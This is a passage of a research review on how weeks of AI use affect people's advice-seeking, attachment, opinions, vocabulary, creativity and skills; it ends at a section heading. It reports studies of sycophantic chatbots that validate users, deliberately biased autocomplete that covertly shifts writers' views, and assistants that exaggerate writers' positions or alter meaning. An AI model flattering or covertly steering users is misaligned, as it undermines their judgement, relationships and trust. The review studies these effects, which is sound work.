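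When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day, but that some of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold. They really did want to keep GPT-4o. They may have always had a taste for that kind of model, and so stayed with it while others moved on, or the model may have helped to form the taste. Their ratings would look the same in both cases, and only a record of what they wanted before they started using GPT-4o could help to tell the two apart.

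## Advice and companionship over weeks of use

Some researchers have questioned people before, during and after weeks of conversation with an AI. They have mostly studied advice on personal problems and companionship, the two uses in which an agreeable or affectionate model seems most likely to change someone. Most of their randomised trials lasted between one and six weeks. The longest-running evidence covers a year of companion use and is observational.

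### Advice from an assistant that agrees

In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people were less willing to make amends after one conversation with an affirming model. They also trusted the model more than people who talked to the comparison version did. In the transcripts, the affirming model mentioned the other person in the conflict, and how that person might see things, less often than the comparison model did, which may explain why people were less willing to make amends.

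Over several weeks, friends and relatives might supply the missing perspective and keep the effect small. Or people might get used to agreement and start to find talking to friends hard work. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies to find out which happens, using GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user thought. The neutral version was harder to make because models tend to agree anyway, so the researchers used a second pass to remove any validating language from each reply.

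In the first study, 228 people said what kind of help they wanted with a personal problem. They wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 SD), but valued practical information equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions of the AI. The sycophantic version gave them more of the help that people in the first study preferred to get from someone close, both emotional support (0.54 SD) and recognition (0.73 SD), but no more useful information than the other version.

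In the third study, 592 people answered questions, straight after such a conversation, about talking the same problem over with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected that making that person understand would take more effort (0.18 SD), and more of them felt they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). Nobody checked whether they later had that talk or how it went.

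The fourth study, the three-week trial, had 1,364 participants, all American adults. They used a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations about situations in which an AI's agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. About 84% of them completed all 12. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions.

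The researchers chose four main outcomes in advance. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not clearly differ on three of them: how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility, and how favourably they rated themselves against other people. The fourth was where people would turn for advice. Both groups still preferred friends and family to the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) in the sycophantic group. By the end, that group was nearly as inclined to ask the AI as to ask friends and family. The shift appeared early and persisted, which is some evidence against a steady build-up over the three weeks.

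The lower satisfaction with real-world interactions, 5.51 against 5.70, was an exploratory outcome, so it deserves less confidence. People without an AI weren't asked about satisfaction, because those questions came during the three weeks and this group completed only the first and last surveys. The trial therefore can't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral AI raised it, compared with no AI.

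Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. That fits their explanation, but the researchers randomised which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt, so something else could have caused both the smaller gap and the drop in satisfaction.

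The effects on the main outcomes were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. This is the pattern expected of diffuse harm, but tests for differences between groups often miss modest ones.

In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, for three turns each, and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a style is therefore unlikely to eliminate sycophancy. However, three turns give only a first impression, and nobody had told the participants about any drawbacks.

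### Whether remembering the user adds to the effect

Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, which could make their advice more persuasive or users more attached. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, a second group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's received neither.

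Personalisation made little difference. People felt about 0.15 points closer to the model with each session, whether or not it was personalised. Neither questionnaire-based nor memory-based personalisation made them closer to it, more likely to accept its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance, or more regretful about what they had shared. After the first session, people with a personalised model were less inclined to take its advice, perhaps because they found its familiarity presumptuous. By the fifth session, that gap had narrowed by about half for the questionnaire group but had not clearly narrowed for the memory group.

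There were some exceptions. People revealed a faster-growing number of personal details when the model remembered them, although they did not report being more open. After five days, people in the memory and unpersonalised groups had also become less comfortable asking other humans for advice, while people in the questionnaire group had not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend, but this is a guess made after seeing the results. Every participant used an AI, so part of the decline could also come from answering the same questions twice.

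The size of the decline matters less than how soon it appeared. It was in the same direction as the change in advice-seeking that Ibrahim and colleagues found. In both trials the effect occurred even though the AI had no memory of the user, so a company probably could not prevent it by removing the memory feature.

### Liking and wanting a friendly chatbot

Someone can keep returning to a companion chatbot that no longer gives them much pleasure. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to seek it again "wanting". The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction they can separate, as when smokers crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

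*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, looked for such a separation with an unusually precise method. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that corresponds to some trait. Adding it to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait:

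h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the vector and λ for the dose. The researchers trained v to bring out what they call relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of caring about the relationship. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, with λ running from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). A written instruction could also make a model friendlier, but the strength of its effect is harder to control, and users can persuade the model to ignore it.

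The 2,028 British adults in the main trial each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also chose at random whether each person discussed emotional and personal matters or British public policy, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

Liking declined, as one would expect of a novelty. The friendly versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4, partly because people tired of them and partly because people warmed to the reserved versions. The researchers measured wanting by separation distress, the sadness people reported when conversations ended. It averaged 6 points higher with the friendly versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendlier ones. People who had used a friendly version became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A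 single session had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

In a healthy friendship, excitement also fades while attachment grows, but the friends usually come to understand each other better. In this trial, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, especially with the friendly versions.

The evidence for wanting has weak points. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been about losing a daily routine. The researchers also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did. Participants in this trial were about twice as likely to do so as people in another study who had only one session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. Within the main trial, the friendly versions as a group received no more goodbyes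 than the reserved ones.

Attachment and enjoyment both peaked at a dose of about 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of 0.28. Making such a model moderately friendlier would therefore increase attachment, though going much further might reduce it.

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. The friendly and reserved versions did not differ in their effects on emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10). The intervals are narrow enough to exclude all but very small average effects after four weeks. However, both groups used an AI, so the results provide little evidence about using an AI compared with using none.

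After a month, people who had emotional conversations had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed policy. A comparison with the one-session group suggests that the policy conversations helped people somewhat and the emotional ones had no effect. That group was not a randomised control, but the result still casts doubt on the assumption that confiding in a general-purpose chatbot every day must help.

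### How common dependence is

There are several estimates of how many people use AI for company, but no good estimate of how many depend on it. In the survey that preceded Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Far more had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for these purposes than had used companion apps.

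Survey figures for American teenagers vary widely with the question asked. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a survey in which 12% turned to chatbots for personal support. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, cite another in which about three-quarters had used an AI companion at least once. Neither figure measures dependence, since someone can use a chatbot daily and still give it up easily.

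Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants, both fell for 18.1%, and liking rose but wanting did not for 13.8%. The other 23.0% wanted the AI more but liked it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming.

This does not mean that 23% of users are dependent. If each person's liking and wanting were equally likely to go up or down, independently of each other, a quarter of people would fall into this group by chance. The classification also records only the direction of a change, not whether it caused the person any trouble.

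The comparison between randomised groups is more useful, because chance affects them all alike. For every 23 people who had a friendly version instead of a reserved one, one more person showed the pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When friendliness was combined with emotional conversations, as it usually is in a companion app, one more person in every 11 showed it. If these early signs often lead to real dependence, an increase of this size would affect many people, but no one has followed the participants long enough to find out.

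### Why heavier users fare worse

Studies of chatbot use often find that the heaviest users are the worst off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same among 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

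Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, this pattern could appear even if heavy use did no damage. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and no effect on any of them. 300 of them have a bad month because of a break-up or a lost job, and half of those respond by using the chatbot heavily. Only 10% of the other 700 use it heavily. Of the 220 heavy users, 68% are then having a bad month, compared with 19% of the 780 light users. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not fully solve the problem, because many of the break-ups would have happened after the first survey.

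To test whether chatbot use itself is harmful, researchers have to assign it at random. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned half of 183 Americans to chat with the companion app Replika for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, and the other half to play word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Participants whom the researchers classed as vulnerable reported no greater impact on their relationships than the others did.

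Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. This could mean that the chatbot made people more eager to see their friends or that it left them feeling they lacked company, and the questions don't distinguish between the two.

In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of respondents who had played the word games had kept playing them, while 22% of those who had used Replika had kept using it. So Replika was not especially habit-forming for people who had not sought it out. People who download a companion app because they want one may react differently.

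This trial was also small, with about 78 people finishing in each group. It had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 SD, but would probably have missed one below about 0.3 SD, such as the 0.20 SD drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues reported. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, the differences between light and heavy users in the four-week trial were also well below the size their trial could reliably detect. A null result from their trial therefore does not rule out harm from heavy use, though it makes a large average harm from ten minutes a day unlikely.

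Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 existing American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. Those who had used the chatbot most intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for company a year later. People who were still heavily engaged spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing.

The differences were tiny. Someone one standard deviation more engaged than the average user would have wellbeing about 0.02 SD lower through reduced contact with other people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link between companion use and lower wellbeing, but their estimates don't support so strong a statement. For intensity of use, reduced contact did not explain a further 0.06 SD. That remainder was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the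 part they explained.

The order of events is also uncertain, because the second survey measured time with other people, companion use and wellbeing at the same time. Someone whose friends had moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. Nearly 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform, and people with lower wellbeing were more likely to return. The researchers corrected for this as far as the data allowed. Their study makes it plausible that companions displace human contact, but the randomised trials have not yet confirmed it.

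### Evidence of benefit

Companion apps appeal to lonely people, and for a while they seem to help. Early evidence came mostly from interviews with existing users, who had presumably stayed because they liked the product. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues reported what they believed was the first causal test. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), they found that a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. That is a real benefit for people who have nobody to call at night.

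The relief from loneliness that chatbots give may not last. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-term students at the university. Each day they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

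Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, told 404 Media that people do report feeling better when asked straight after a chat, and compared the effect to eating sweets. This would reconcile her results with those of De Freitas and colleagues. But students who text each other may become friends, an advantage no chatbot can offer. According to the review, there had also been face-to-face contact before the texting, and it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. The trial may therefore have been somewhat biased against the chatbot.

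A chatbot with a different purpose had better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, the companion app that used no manipulative farewells in the study of goodbyes. Its chatbot holds short conversations and then suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk. For six weeks, 486 students at three American colleges either had the app or were on a waiting list for it. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster among students with the app. They also gained in belonging and resilience, and by the sixth week their positive mood was 0.33 SD higher than the control group's. Depression, anxiety and stress did not improve.

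These gains are encouraging, but most of the significant results would have lost their significance with slightly different data. Students who know they have been given a wellbeing app may also report feeling better for that reason alone. Two of the researchers work for the company and sit on its board, and De Freitas, also a co-author, advises it and owns shares. The academics who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties. Other teams should repeat the trial with a comparison app that has no AI.

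Chatbots may be more helpful in clinical use. Psychiatric News (2025) reports promising results from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in 210 adults with marked symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. Therabot's developers trained it on therapy dialogues written by experts. Therapy bots deliver a defined treatment, and their patients have more room to improve than the average user, so these results do not apply to a general-purpose assistant or a virtual girlfriend.

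### Where the trials agree and where they conflict

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Effect on wellbeing or social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral AI | Slightly less satisfaction with social interactions; no difference in mood |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Friendly or reserved AI | None detected |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Different voices and topics | None detected |
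| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | None detected on loneliness or social health |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Less loneliness only with a fellow student |
| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Wellbeing app or waiting list | Small gains in mood, loneliness and belonging |

The most consistent finding across the trials is that agreeable and friendly models make people feel better right after a conversation but do not improve their wellbeing some weeks later. The exception is Flourish, which directed its users back to other people. None of the randomised trials found that an ordinary chatbot made the average user much lonelier or more depressed within a month, which is evidence against rapid, widespread harm.

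People did become more willing to ask the AI for advice, to see it as something like a friend, or to want AI companionship in future. These changes are harder to call good or bad. Being willing to ask an AI probably leaves a person better off if they have no one else to ask, but may not if they have wise friends.

The results conflict on whether people feel better understood by an AI over time. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, this feeling grew over 12 sessions, even with the neutral AI, and in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness grew over five sessions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, feeling understood declined over four weeks. People may warm to an AI for the first dozen conversations and then tire of it. The trials also used different models, topics and questions, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

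The studies also conflict on whether AI displaces human company. Sycophantic AI did not reduce the time people spent with others over three weeks, but heavy users of Character.AI saw less of other people after a year. Perhaps displacement takes longer than three weeks, or people who see little of others turn to AI companions, or both.

### What three or four weeks cannot show

Friendships change slowly. Someone who confides in an assistant instead of a friend for three weeks may skip two or three conversations without the friend noticing. After two years of this, the friend may have stopped calling. A short trial could record the early change in habit but not the later loss, and the change it records could also disappear by the following month. Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the effects they found would intensify or level off.

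These trials also show little about what happens when people stop using the AI. A person's satisfaction with their friends might recover within days of giving up a sycophantic AI, but the harm may last longer if they have learned to expect instant understanding. Guingrich and Graziano contacted their participants again a month later, but their trial had found no effect on relationships, so they could not measure whether one persisted.

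Another obstacle is that the researchers paid people to keep up a fixed routine. This prevents those who dislike the chatbot from drifting away, and may also restrain those who would have used it for hours. Most of the people who had chatted with Replika stopped when the payments ended. A companion app's business depends on the few who continue, and a trial that recruits from the general population will include few of them.

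Rare, serious harm would be hard to detect even with perfect data. If a chatbot pushed one user in 1,000 into severe dependence within a month, a group of 1,000 participants would contain no such case 37% of the time. If a case did occur, the researchers could not tell it from a crisis that would have happened anyway. Trials also exclude or protect the people most at risk. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout. Akbulut and colleagues found in a pilot that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions to prevent this. The change was right, but it means their results describe a safer product than some of those people use at home.

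## Effects of everyday AI help on opinions, language and skills

People mostly use AI assistants for tasks such as writing emails, essays or code, but the help can also change their opinions, language and skills. A writer may come to agree with a sentence the assistant suggested, thousands of writers may start to sound alike, and someone who always has help may never learn to work without it. Researchers have found signs of all three effects, but they have seldom followed the same people for more than a few weeks.

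### How a suggested sentence can change the writer's mind

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant, a version of GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed the assistant to favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other, but didn't tell the participants.

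People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to take the assistant's side in their posts. Their answers to a survey afterwards also shifted. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

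Laziness can't easily explain the survey answers. It could explain the posts, since people paid for a task may accept whatever gets it finished, but participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions. Only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes it less likely that they were trying to please the researchers. New arguments may have persuaded some of them, although the posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence, which doesn't look like gradual persuasion.

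Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar effect with newer models and five other topics in a *Science Advances* study published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and a biased assistant moved their attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as much as an openly persuasive chatbot moved people on a basic income. People who instead read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing moved less. Writing with the assistant therefore seems to add to the effect, unless people just skimmed the list.

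The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task. People who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, while those who wrote alone did not. In the first experiment, the shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. But these people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may already have differed from the control group.

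Four of the six authors had also worked on the 2023 experiment, and no independent team appears to have repeated it. Both studies measured only short-term effects. Opinions changed by a chatbot's arguments usually return most of the way to where they started within months, and the changes in these studies may fade too. But people who use the same assistant every day would keep seeing its suggestions, and nobody has tested the effect of that repeated exposure.

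The writing process may explain part of the effect. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. Writers often paused to think, saw a suggestion before they had finished the thought, and began deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion. If they did, they kept the idea and added their own examples. They felt in full control because they could have rejected any suggestion.

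Logs of 1,291 sessions fit this account. People accepted about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner, presumably because they spent time judging suggestions. After they saw a suggestion on a topic, their odds of writing about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. Some of that link may run the other way, since the assistant's suggestions pick up topics the writer has already started on. People with the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected, which is stronger evidence of the assistant's influence.

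Psychologists have several theories of why writing something makes people believe it. People may infer their opinions from what they have written, adjust their opinions to avoid feeling inconsistent, or have one side's arguments fresh in mind. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for long-run harm because arguments that are only fresh in mind should fade sooner than a view the writer has adopted.

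### Whether warnings help

Few people noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those with a biased assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in views, co-author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. But the experiment split 1,097 people among several conditions and four topics, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

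Warnings may work better when people can tell that an AI is trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies in which some people read a general warning before talking with a model that tried to change their minds, and concludes that such warnings offer some protection. Someone debating a chatbot can treat it as an opponent, but someone finishing a sentence with AI help is thinking about the sentence and may not connect the warning with the words on the screen.

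### What ordinary assistants do to opinions on paper

The assistants in the co-writing experiments had instructions to take sides. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants without such instructions. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

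Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. Readers who did not know how the paragraphs had been produced rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped, and 7.8 points more confident. They also rated the writers as friendlier and less angry. All three models distorted impressions in much the same way. The distortion was about half as large when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph as when it had only a rating.

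Most of the writers said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme. Warning them that it tends to do so did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred its text. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect either. The researchers then had it produce several drafts and used other models, trained on readers' ratings, to select the one that seemed closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%. The selected drafts also sounded less confident and less clear, and writers like both qualities. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval therefore has little reason to remove the exaggeration.

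*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like the opposite. In the study, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a model. Essays that took no side were 69% more common among participants who had the model write much of their essay than among those without access. Participants chose how heavily to rely on the model, so those with no firm view may have been more likely to let it write. The two results are compatible if models amplify an opinion they are given and write a balanced essay when given none.

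AI can change the meaning of a text even when asked only to correct the grammar. In 2021, a student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. This helps him form his own ideas, but he would still have to check that the edited text had not changed them.

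Neither study measured whether the writers' own opinions changed. The evidence that co-writing with AI changes writers' opinions comes from deliberately biased assistants, while research on ordinary assistants has looked at how writers come across to others. Ordinary assistants can still influence readers, who in the British study were 1.4 points more persuaded by the AI-assisted paragraphs than by the human ones.

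### Words that spread into speech

Vocabulary is one of the few areas where researchers can track AI's influence outside an experiment for more than a year. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words unusually often, above all "delve". Hearing such a word in unscripted conversation is better evidence that AI has influenced someone's vocabulary than finding it in an essay, where the writer may have pasted it in.

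Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts after using a classifier to remove scripted speech. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same trend before its release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than expected (95% interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

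Ordinary changes in fashion are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers found no similar rise when they repeated the analysis with earlier dates. It is harder to tell whether speakers picked up the words from ChatGPT itself or from colleagues and articles. An experiment with 496 people shows that people can pick up words directly from a chatbot. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they used the chatbot's word in 58% of descriptions of new pictures and the alternative in 23%. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

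Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts. By then, people had begun to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI had made a newer model free. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed common. Saying "delve" is harmless, but tracking the word shows how AI's influence spreads. People seem to have corrected for it once they noticed it, which would be harder with an opinion or a way of framing a problem.

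### Better work that looks more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment on shared ideas, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness, roughly a story's promise as a publishable book, by 9.0%. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and close to zero for the most creative.

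The researchers also converted each story into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how close it was to the others in its group. Stories by people with access to AI were 0.7 to 0.9 points closer together on a 100-point scale. Unaided stories differed by only about 8 points on this measure, so the increase was around a tenth of that range. Access to five AI ideas did not make the stories more alike than access to one.

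Later work mostly agrees, though results differ widely between studies. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pools earlier experiments, finds that people working with AI produce less diverse ideas, at least in some settings. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that when AI did more of the creative work, stories drew on more genres (4.07 per story, compared with 3.45 without AI) but drew less on personal experience. Whether AI reduces variety therefore depends partly on what researchers count. Design may also matter, since *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) concludes that giving the AI varied personas can reduce the loss of diversity.

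Population studies show the same pattern outside the laboratory. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. They played better, but their opening moves became more alike. The review also cites an analysis of 67.9 million research papers. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, this analysis found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. Nobody assigned these scientists to use AI, and those who adopt it may be more ambitious or work in crowded fields with plenty of data. Much of the AI in their papers also predates chatbots.

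### When sameness is a harm

Uniform spelling does no harm, and letters of complaint are better when they are all clear. Variety matters more when a group needs only its best idea. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and AI raises the average by 0.3 standard deviations (SD) but reduces the standard deviation by 20%. The table shows the expected quality of the best idea, in SD above the average unaided idea.

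| Number of ideas | Best without AI | Best with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.31 |

With these invented figures, AI helps a person who has one idea but hurts a field that chooses the best of a hundred, even though the average idea improves. The field loses more if the ideas also resemble one another. The story experiment gives some reason for optimism, because the most creative writers did as well with AI as without it. The less creative writers caught up in quality, and the best stories did not suffer.

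Making people's writing more alike also does harm when the differences carry information. In the British study, AI made the least confident-sounding writers seem 18 points more confident, but added only 3 points for the most confident-sounding. This is fairer to people who write badly, but employers learn less from comparing application letters. Röttger and colleagues suggest that some employers may already be turning to other evidence.

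Peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers, depends on independent opinions. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews from a leading 2026 AI conference. A detection tool had classified 21% of them as AI-generated. The researchers compared the two kinds of review on papers that had one AI-generated and one human-written review. On average, the AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher and put less weight on clarity and significance. Reviewers who break the rules by using AI may be more lenient anyway, and the detector makes some mistakes. But if AI is causing these differences, it is changing what counts as good research, including for scientists who never use it.

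### Losing a skill, never learning it and giving it up

People can be less able to work without AI because a skill has decayed, because they never learned it, or because they sensibly decided they no longer need it. A test taken without AI gives a low score in all three cases, so researchers have to know what people could do before they started using AI.

The most discussed evidence of skill decay comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors were experienced, and the date of an examination determined whether they used the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months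 afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A fall of that size would matter to patients if AI caused it. But the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before AI was introduced. AI should have made up for some loss of skill, so something else may have changed too. The study also ended after three months, so it could not show whether detection recovered.

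The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers assigned the help at random. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students during mathematics lessons. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without a chatbot, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice than students without a chatbot, and about as well in the exam.

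*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial by researchers at Anthropic, found a similar harm among adults. In the trial, 52 programmers worked on a task using a software library that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without it, and were not significantly faster. Some people with AI scored well, typically those who asked it to explain things as well as to write code. They chose that approach themselves, so they may have scored well because they were keener to learn. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain.

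Both trials tested people soon after they practised, so it is unclear whether they would have caught up later. A longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), followed people for a month as they discussed possible misinformation with an AI. The AI helped them during the sessions, but their independent reasoning in the conversations did not improve. About 6% of what they contributed showed independent thinking at the start and 7% at the end, a difference that chance could easily explain, so the study found no gain in skill but also no evidence of a loss.

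Giving up a skill can be worthwhile if the help is reliable and nearly always available. In a hypothetical clinic, doctors find adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI is introduced and in 34% with it, but once they are used to it, they find them in only 22.4% without it. The clinic finds adenomas in more patients overall than before if it uses AI in more than about 52% of examinations. If it used AI only every second day, patients as a group would be slightly worse off.

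Losing a skill, or never learning it, does more harm when people need that skill to check the AI's work. A programmer who forgets a library's commands can look them up, but one who never learned how the library works may not notice when the AI's code is wrong. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the gap between the groups was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people need most when they supervise an AI.

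## Experiments that can detect slow effects

Most of the trials described so far followed a few hundred or a few thousand people for weeks. That is often enough to detect the effect of a single conversation, but not a small effect that takes a year to appear. Researchers have better designs for slow effects, most of them developed to study social media, job training and online advertising.

### How many people a trial needs

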